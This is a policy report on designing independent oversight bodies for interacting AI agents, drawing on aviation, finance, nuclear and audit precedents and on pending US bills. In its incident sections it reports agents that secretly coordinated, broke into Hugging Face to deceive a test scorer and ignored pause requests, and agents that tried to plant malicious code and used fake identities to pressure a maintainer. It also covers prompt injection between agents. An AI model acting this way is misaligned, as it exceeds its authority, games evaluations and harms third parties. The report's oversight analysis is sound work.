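# Independent oversight bodies for deployed multi-agent AI systems: design choices and precedents from other industries

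## Why interacting AI agents need outside monitoring

Independent oversight of multi-agent AI systems means that an organisation that neither builds nor runs the AI agents monitors them, investigates them and, where necessary, restricts them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other software, with little human direction. Most current agents pair a large language model with software that turns the model's output into actions, returns the results to the model and repeats this until the task ends. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. For example, two assistants that book meetings in the same calendar are a multi-agent system.

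An agent's developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the agent or the model inside it, and its deployer puts it to use. One company often does both. An oversight body is an organisation, separate from the developers and deployers, that records, monitors, investigates or restricts the agents they run. Financial markets and civil aviation have long had bodies that do comparable work, and these supply many of the precedents for AI.

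Agents from different companies do not yet deal with one another on a large scale. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups on behalf of the Australian government. They found that in mid-2026 companies mainly used agents to help their own staff or, under tight restrictions, to deal with customers. Companies rarely connected agents on purpose. But consumers had begun to send their own agents to companies' customer services, and no compliance department oversees those consumers. Some multi-agent systems will therefore form without anyone deciding to build them.

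### What each firm can see

Suppose a café chain's buying agent orders coffee beans from a wholesaler's selling agent, and a payment company's agent settles the invoices. The selling agent answers each order with "accepted", which the wholesaler uses to mean only that the order is in the queue. The buying agent counts an order as placed only when the reply contains "confirmed", and otherwise orders again after an hour. The wholesaler's pricing rule treats the repeat orders as rising demand and raises the price. The payment agent pays each invoice because it matches an order and is within the limit per payment. By morning the café chain has bought nine times the beans it wanted, at a price that rose with every order, and the wholesaler has none left for its other customers.

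Each firm's monitoring looks normal throughout. The café chain's log shows a series of permitted retries, each below the spending limit. The wholesaler's log shows a busy night, and the payment company's invoices all match. No agent departed from its instructions, and testing any one of them alone would probably have found nothing wrong. Someone comparing all three logs would have spotted the loop by the third order.

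This is an interaction incident, meaning a harm or a breach of set limits that arises from what several agents do together and that no one can trace to one agent alone. Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem a population-scale monitoring gap, in which a deployer can see everything its own agents do but none of the wider pattern they belong to. More diligent monitoring inside each firm does not close the gap, because the missing facts are in the other firms' records.

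Some failures between firms are hard to put right even when it is clear who is at fault. In one example, a company authorises its buying agent to spend up to $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The fault lies in the buyer's systems, but the seller now holds a commitment, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

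How much an outside body could add depends on who can already observe the whole system. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can in principle monitor the entire system. Where several organisations join a marketplace or platform with common rules, the operator can require them to share data and can suspend an agent that misbehaves. On the open internet, no one has that kind of control, and the infrastructure for monitoring whole populations of agents does not yet exist. The need for an outside body is clearest here. In a marketplace, the need depends on whether the operator has reason to monitor, which varies with the type of failure.

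### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) provides the usual classification of these failures. It sorts them by whether the agents have the same goals and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment rather than a deployed system. They trained one language model on American driving conventions, where drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull to the left. Each convention works when all drivers follow it. But when both models were given descriptions of the same road scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

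Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome among agents with partly different goals when another outcome would have made at least one party better off and none worse off. This includes war and overfishing. In 2011, two sellers' pricing bots on Amazon adjusted their prices in response to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook. Hammond and colleagues mention this case only in passing, in their discussion of markets, but it seems to meet their definition, since neither seller could hope to sell at that price. Those bots were far simpler than today's agents, and the evidence for language models comes from simulation. In one benchmark that Hammond and colleagues describe, 15 models managed shared fishing grounds, pastures and pollution limits, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of runs.

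Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically at the expense of a third party. German petrol stations provide an example from deployed systems. After stations began adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose where they had competitors nearby, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. This can happen without developers intending it, because a program that searches for profitable prices may learn that matching a rival's increase earns more than undercutting it.

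The three types give firms very different reasons to monitor their agents. The café chain in the example above loses money, so it will complain. Collusion usually benefits the companies whose agents take part, as Reid and colleagues point out, while customers bear the cost. A firm that finds its pricing agent unusually profitable has little reason to ask why, and a marketplace that earns a commission on each sale may have little more. A company that instructs its agents to limit their use of a shared resource will lose out to competitors that do not, so restraint has to come from rules that bind everyone.

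Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' incentives and may get worse as capabilities improve. If this is right, the failures that persist will tend to be the ones deployers are least willing or able to police, which is a stronger argument for outside monitoring than the visibility problem alone.

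Most of the evidence from systems in use still concerns older software, including the trading algorithms that contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010. An exception is Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts for other agents to read and obey. The figure does not show how many succeeded. Security researchers could link the platform's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. An organisation whose agent obeyed such a post might notice one odd request and dismiss it, when agents in other organisations with no connection to the platform could already be following the same instructions.

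### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented incident involving many agents took place in July 2026, during testing rather than in a deployed product. OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. An unreleased research model drove most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI also sells, played a smaller part.

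OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its production systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

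Impossible tasks seem to have triggered the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a shortcut to the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained that way. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. On either account the effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

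This was an interaction incident because the result depended so much on the group. Agents divided the work among themselves, and some put their own exercise at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone. Goals also passed from agent to agent. One agent noted in its reasoning that its task did not cover an attack on Hugging Face, and it paused; another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. However, some agents' programs blocked the work of others and kept running despite requests to pause, which is miscoordination in the sense described above.

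Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then its staff had reviewed more than 17,000 recorded events and recognised the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, but they did not know which model was behind it or who was running it. The company reported the incident to law enforcement and advised its users, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts.

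OpenAI had received several warnings by this time. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic caused an outage. The company made repairs and resumed testing. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

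On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Two days later an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems prompted a new investigation. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies connected their investigations only by comparing these findings. OpenAI learned of its agents' role nine days after they first broke in and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly. It announced its responsibility on 21 July.

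The incident is weaker evidence for outside monitoring than it may appear, because better internal monitoring might have prevented it. One company ran all the attacking agents and could have watched them all. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

During the delay in July, each company held part of the record and neither had a reason to send its part to the other. A body that received reports from both might have matched the credentials sooner. This would probably not have spared Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion only in the week when it ended, but agents remained active inside OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. When deployed agents come from many companies and the evidence is spread over more than two sets of logs, a chance match between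 credentials would be an unreliable means of detection.

### A proposal for several independent overseers

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had proposed outside oversight of agent networks seven months earlier, in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task that humans routinely perform, may emerge from a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, and another analyses the trends, and together they produce a financial report that none could have produced alone. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. If general capability can build up across a network, no developer will have the whole system to test.

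Their response has four layers: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and external regulation. They do not expect any single layer to be enough, and the arrangement works only if the layers tend to fail for different reasons.

Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent entities with the authority to monitor multi-agent markets, identify and investigate incidents, and intervene when necessary. Trained and certified professionals could do this work, given suitable tools and clear ways to escalate concerns. Automated overseers might help them keep up, since agents may interact far more often than people can follow. The overseers would also need protection, because groups of agents might manipulate them or overwhelm them with information.

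The case for such entities does not depend on the AGI hypothesis. The failures that Hammond and colleagues describe can occur in systems far short of general intelligence, and Tomašev and colleagues intend their measures to apply to less capable agents too. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their framework addresses a future large-scale network and that many of its components still need development.

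The framework leaves two difficulties for the design of an oversight body. First, it assumes a controlled market, separate from the open internet, which agents enter only after registering an identity tied to a legal owner. Registration lets overseers know whom they are watching, but nobody can compel agents to register on the open internet, where the monitoring gap is widest. The second difficulty is capture. Central infrastructure makes enforcement possible, but whoever gains control of it, whether a powerful company or the agents themselves, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger but leave it largely unsolved. They also do not specify who would appoint and pay the overseers, or what should happen when overseers disagree about whether to stop a group of agents.

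### The tasks of an oversight body

Turning the proposal into a working institution involves eight tasks. The founders must give the body a legal form that protects it from the companies it watches. The body must then gain access to those companies' models, logs, documents and staff. It also needs records that link an action to an agent and an agent to a responsible organisation, across company boundaries. It needs these records to reconstruct even the café chain's night of orders, and to watch for patterns that no single firm can see.

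Monitoring will miss things, so the body must also receive reports of incidents and near misses (events that caused no harm but easily could have) and investigate the serious ones. Some will require a halt (an order or mechanism that suspends or limits running agents) and a decision about when the agents may restart. The remaining task is to settle who has standing, meaning a recognised right to order, request, take part in or contest an intervention. In July 2026, Hugging Face was under attack from agents it could not identify, and the only company able to stop the agents did not know it was running them.

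## Choosing the body's legal form and protecting its independence

OpenAI controlled which outsiders could examine its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, objected to this in The Guardian, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. As far as they knew, no one had examined the incident without the company's consent. Several attorneys general had shown an interest, but Arnold and Llerena thought no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to establish the technical facts.

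A body that can work without such consent needs a legal form, which determines who appoints its leaders, who funds it and what it can compel companies to do. Other industries have used five main forms.

| Form and example | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | What it can compel | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative board: National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | The president, with the Senate's approval | Congress | Evidence and testimony, but no changes | Railways went without a safety system it recommended for decades |
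| Regulator: Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The president, with the Senate's approval | Congress, largely from taxes on flying | Compliance with its rules, through fines and licences | It relied on Boeing's staff to certify the 737 MAX |
| Self-regulatory organisation under a public regulator: Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Its own board and its member firms | Member firms | Members' records, testimony and compliance | Its predecessor tolerated a pricing habit that cost investors money |
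| Industry-run body: Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Nuclear operators | Nuclear operators | Nothing by law | One plant's managers disregarded its warnings for years |
| Licensed private auditors: pollution auditors in Gujarat, India | The audited plant chooses its auditor | The audited plant | Very little; the regulator acts on their reports | 29% of audits falsely showed compliance |

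### Separating the investigator from the regulator

The NTSB investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, but it cannot fine companies or order them to change anything. It publishes findings and recommendations, and others decide whether to act on them.

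Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator, the FAA. This was awkward because an accident may show that the regulator's rules were inadequate. In 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 in flight. The NTSB recommended changes to the door's lock and the cabin floor, but the FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. Two years later, another DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people.

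The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the US Department of Transportation. Congress reasoned that the board would sometimes have to criticise other agencies and their officials, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was entirely separate from them.

The argument seems even stronger for interaction incidents. In the café chain's case no agent disobeyed its instructions, so an investigator would have to look at the marketplace's rules, the messaging standard and whichever regulator approved them. If that regulator ran the inquiry, it would be judging its own work. The FAA was in this position in 2018, after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. It had let Boeing employees do much of the certification on its behalf. Its analysts estimated that the design, left unchanged, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life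 of the fleet. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a repair, and a second one crashed within five months of the first.

A board that can only recommend may wait a long time for results. Around 1970, the NTSB began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before a collision. Congress required them on main lines in 2008, a month after a crash in California killed 25 people. One partial remedy is a duty to reply. The US transportation secretary must answer each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and explain any rejection. An AI law could place the same duty on developers, deployers and marketplace operators.

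Full separation may not be necessary everywhere. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport but has a good reputation for independence, because law and custom keep ministers out of its inquiries. The US Cyber Safety Review Board had much weaker protection. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 under an executive order, with members from federal agencies and private companies. Lawfare presents it as a precedent for investigating AI incidents. Even so, the board was willing to criticize a major company in one report. After Chinese state-backed hackers reached US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

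But the board had no subpoena power, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. It also did not fully control its own agenda. The executive order told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered several government departments, but it examined a flaw in widely used software instead. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telephone companies, and it did not need an act of Congress to do so. Four Democratic senators, including Mark Warner of Virginia, asked the department to restore the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

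### Protection from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until recently, Congress could also protect a board with its own statute by fixing its members' terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". NTSB members had this protection when President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Brown learned of his dismissal from a short email that gave no reason, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Fortune (2025) reported that experts could not remember a board member being dismissed this way before.

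*Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) describes a second dismissal, that of Todd Inman, a Republican, in March 2026. The White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing meetings. Inman denied the accusations. The board briefly had three members, the minimum it needs to act, and more than 1,000 open cases.

The Supreme Court largely settled the legal question on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates consumer protection and competition. Six of the nine justices held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which independent commissions had relied.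 The majority had no doubt that the FTC exercises executive power, because it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies.

The justices did not define how far that power extends. They left open the possibility of removal protection for bodies that exercise none of it, and in a separate case the same day they upheld such protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the bank's distinct history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The New Republic's *Supreme Court Gives Trump More Power Over Independent Agencies* reports that the court later declined to hear the case of Gwynne Wilcox, a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board.

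On 31 October 2026, a federal district judge, Dabney Friedrich, dismissed Brown's lawsuit and held that NTSB members exercise executive power too, so even a board that only investigates may not escape the ruling. RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026) lists the functions that Friedrich counted as executive. They include investigating accidents, which a new AI board would have to do, and issuing binding regulations, which it could do without. A higher court may disagree, but for now anyone designing a federal board should assume that the president can dismiss its members, especially if the board can subpoena private companies.

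Congress still has other means of limiting a president's influence. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointments, rules of procedure, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes that would require support from the minority party. But the last two could help a president stop an AI board's investigation, because dismissing enough members would leave the board unable to vote.

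It may be safer to rely on duties that bind whoever sits on the board. A statute could require the board to open an inquiry whenever an incident meets set criteria, and to publish its findings by a deadline. Arnold and Llerena propose clear triggers mainly to protect companies from open-ended investigations, but triggers would also make it harder for a new appointee to ignore an inconvenient case. Triggers would not guarantee a good investigation, however. Congress may also find it hard to take back powers it grants now because, as Justice Gorsuch observed in a concurring opinion, a president would probably veto any attempt.

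*Slaughter* applies to US federal officers, so it does not restrict state governments or other countries. Making the body private is a less certain way to avoid the ruling. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 as a private non-profit corporation to supervise the auditors of public companies, but in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that shielded its members from removal. A private body that does not rely on the government for its appointments or powers would be safer from the president, but it would need another source of authority over companies.

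### Bodies that an industry pays for

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that oversees US securities brokers and monitors trading across markets. Its authority comes from compulsory membership for brokers that deal with the public. FINRA can obtain records and testimony without subpoena power because a firm that refuses may lose its membership and with it the right to do business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

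This model has failed in a case directly relevant to collusion between agents. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found from price data that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq market and also policed its dealers. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had not enforced its rules properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The association then separated its policing from the running of the market and gave outsiders more seats on its boards.

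An agent marketplace could adopt the FINRA model, with membership as a condition of trading and a public regulator above it. It would need the same separation between regulator and marketplace from the start, since a marketplace that earns commission has a stake in the trades it polices. Expelling members might also be too slow. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body was exercising so much power over a company's survival. The model does not work on the open internet unless someone can make membership a condition of taking part.

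INPO has no legal powers. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, because they feared that another accident at any one plant could close them all. Its teams inspect and rate each plant, and INPO shares the ratings with the operators' chief executives but not with the public. Poor ratings embarrass executives in front of their peers and can raise a plant's insurance costs.

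This pressure had little effect on the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO criticised repeatedly during the 1980s. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the company's board until its senior executives left. The episode suggests that companies heed an industry body's warnings when a regulator is ready to act on the same facts.

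The leading AI developers may share some of the nuclear operators' fear, since a disaster involving one company's agents could bring restrictions on all of them. But AI developers compete fiercely, whereas nuclear operators at that time mostly served separate regions, so the developers have more reason to keep what they learn to themselves. Deployers have even less in common. A café chain, for example, would not expect to close because another firm's buying agent had caused a shortage. An industry-run body might therefore help developers share technical lessons, but it would be a poor choice for policing dealings between thousands of deployers.

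### Who pays the auditors

Several US proposals would leave much of the checking to private auditors. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, independent verification organisations would audit AI developers, with the Department of Commerce overseeing them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the draft later became the FRONTIER Act. Senator Warner has introduced a bill that would direct the FTC to create independent bodies to vet companies selling AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

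The best evidence on whether such auditors tell the truth comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions and sent the results to the regulator.

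The system's rules were strict. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who cheated. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably hadn't taken them.

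The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for audit by private firms. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
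- Technical staff from an independent agency made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings, usually within a few weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution below the legal limit when the re-check found it was above. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the pollution levels they reported were 50% to 70% higher. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between plants), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

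Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not paying them. Better training or stricter certification would therefore probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Other evidence from the trial suggests that the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that the results may not hold in other industries.

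The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI agents. A second inspector can measure the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar reading, but agents may behave differently each time, and auditors have few agreed limits to test them against. One alternative would be to give two auditors the same logs separately and compare their conclusions. The payment rules would be easier to copy. The first things to check in a scheme of private AI audits are whether the company can choose its auditor and whether it can refuse to rehire that auditor after a bad report.

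Even honest auditors would miss many interaction incidents, including the café chain's, if each examined only one company. They can test whether a firm's logs are complete and its limits work, but another body has to combine the firms' records.

### The Markey and Warner bills

Two Senate bills would create new federal boards, but neither had become law by early December 2026. Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act follows the NTSB model. The president would nominate the board's five members, subject to Senate approval, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov, but it could not make rules. It could also examine failures by regulators and would run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting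 near misses.

Markey's bill would correct the main weaknesses of the Cyber Safety Review Board by giving its successor a statutory basis and subpoena power. After *Slaughter*, though, the new board's members would probably have no protection from dismissal. Its remit is also narrower than its name suggests, covering major cybersecurity incidents, particularly those that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify, but pricing agents that learned to keep petrol expensive would not, because they don't breach anyone's security.

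By contrast, Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would place its Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. The institute's director, the commerce and treasury secretaries, and the heads of the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency would each choose at least one member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, some with ties to AI developers and some without. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once, and would have to disclose their financial interests and stay out of decisions that benefited them or their employers.

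The Risk Board would work out how to test which AI capabilities pose serious risks, and develop good practice on matters such as cybersecurity and the documents that developers publish about their models. It would not investigate incidents. Elsewhere, the bill provides for a voluntary incident database and would give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models before release. The bill's definition of those models includes systems that combine several models, so it would cover some multi-agent products. But the duties fall on the system's provider, and a group of agents that interact on the open internet has no single provider.

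Five officials would each choose at least one government member, so no single official would choose the whole board, but the president can dismiss all five. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* left unclear whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers appointed by a department head. Although Warner signed the senators' letter about the Cyber Safety Review Board, this board would also be inside a department.

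A third proposal, the ROOT CAUSE Act from Republican Morgan Luttrell and Democrat Ritchie Torres, appeared in the House on 18 November. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would have no enforcement power and could open an investigation only if a majority of its members agreed. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* adds that the board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and that nobody would face liability based on its findings. CISA helps protect federal networks, so a board inside it might have to examine its parent agency's mistakes, as the NTSB did before 1975.

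Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027, and supporters must then reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers and appear eager to investigate AI companies. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their jurisdiction. A new agency could meet the same resistance.

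### Who investigates the overseer?

An oversight body that tests agents can itself cause an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models for the government. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test (AI Security Institute, *Incident Report*, 2026). The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters to measure what they could do.

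The institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 actions it had not authorised, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Agents also created false online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute knows of no resulting harm.

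It was partly at fault. It had set up the tasks wrongly, so they had no apparent solution, and it acknowledged that this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods, Cyber Daily reported. Staff had also assumed they did not need to tell the models not to deceive people. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month after OpenAI, too, gave them exercises they could not solve.

The institute disclosed the incident within about a week, and in October it published a further inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. Its openness compares well with that of many companies. But it had designed the test, run the agents, discovered the problem and explained the causes, and it belongs to a government department that also promotes the British AI industry. An investigator in that position has to divide the blame between the models and its own colleagues, and readers of its reports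 cannot easily tell whether it did so fairly.

The NTSB largely avoids this problem because it operates no aircraft and directs no air traffic. When an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB could examine the Army and the FAA's controllers as an outsider. Similarly, a body that investigates AI incidents should not run risky tests of agents. If one organisation must do both, the law should treat it as a deployer whenever it runs agents, require it to report incidents as other deployers must, and name another body to investigate them. That body could be a counterpart in another country or a panel that the legislature appoints. The software project's maintainer could then complain to someone other than the institute whose agents had targeted the project.

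### The case against a new body

One objection is that a new body would duplicate existing work. After a serious incident, a company may already face the police, attorneys general and its industry's regulator, all wanting the same logs. The bills in Congress would add boards in three places, along with the FTC's vetting bodies. Arnold and Llerena answer that Congress could limit investigations to a single agency and give it priority over the others. The NTSB has such priority over other federal agencies, except where an accident appears to be a crime. This answer works for a single new investigator but would not work if Congress passed all the bills.

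Delay is another objection to creating a new body, which would have to hire scarce experts and win the companies' cooperation. Setting one up need not be slow, however. INPO and the Cyber Safety Review Board each started work within about nine months of the accident or order that led to them. A full NTSB inquiry often lasts more than a year, and in that time developers may replace the AI models involved in an incident several times. But the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within weeks of a major accident, long before it reaches a conclusion about the cause. An AI board could do the same, since the main things other deployers would need to know quickly are which agents were involved and how they had interacted.

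Capture is a more serious worry. Few people understand these systems well, and most of them work, or hope to work, for the companies the body would oversee. Warner's disclosure and recusal rules would help with individual decisions but not with a general sympathy for the industry. Public funding would remove the financial pressure that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, but after *Slaughter* it would leave a federal body exposed to pressure from the president instead. Tomašev and colleagues prefer several independent overseers, which would partly address capture because a company or politician would have to influence all of them. However, several overseers would also duplicate more work, so a designer cannot fully satisfy both objections.

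Finally, existing regulators may be enough. A financial regulator understands trading agents better than a general AI board would, and regulators already have legal powers, staff and relationships with companies. Reid and colleagues found that agents from different companies still rarely deal with one another. The harm a new body could prevent today is therefore probably small. These are good reasons to leave rules and penalties with the regulators that already have them.

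Those reasons are weaker grounds for leaving investigation with the existing regulators. The café chain, its wholesaler and the payment company could answer to three different regulators, each entitled to a third of the record. None would have a duty to assemble all of it, and each might find that its own rules had contributed to the problem. A small investigative board with subpoena power could fill this gap without taking over any regulator's work. It could start with a few dozen staff and expand if incidents increased.

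## Getting audit access to models, logs and staff

Authorities usually issue subpoenas after something has gone wrong. To catch a problem earlier, such as a café chain's ordering loop that could empty a wholesaler's warehouse, an oversight body would need routine audit access, meaning the right of outsiders to examine models, logs and documents and to interview staff. AI companies still largely decide which outsiders to admit and what to show them, and they have some say over what the outsiders publish.

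### Five levels of access

Auditors' access ranges from an ordinary customer account to interviews with a company's engineers. Each level lets them answer a different question about agents that interact.

| What outsiders can examine | What they can learn about interacting agents | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How an agent responds to a given message from another agent | How often such exchanges happen |
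| The product with safeguards relaxed | What agents could do to one another if the safeguards failed | Whether agents in use ever do it |
| Logs and reasoning records | What running agents did, and the reasons they wrote down | The other firm's side of the exchange |
| Model weights and training data | Whether training encouraged the behaviour, and whether other agents built on the same model may share it | How customers have set up their agents |
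| Internal documents and staff | What the company knew and how it responded | Problems that nobody in the company noticed |

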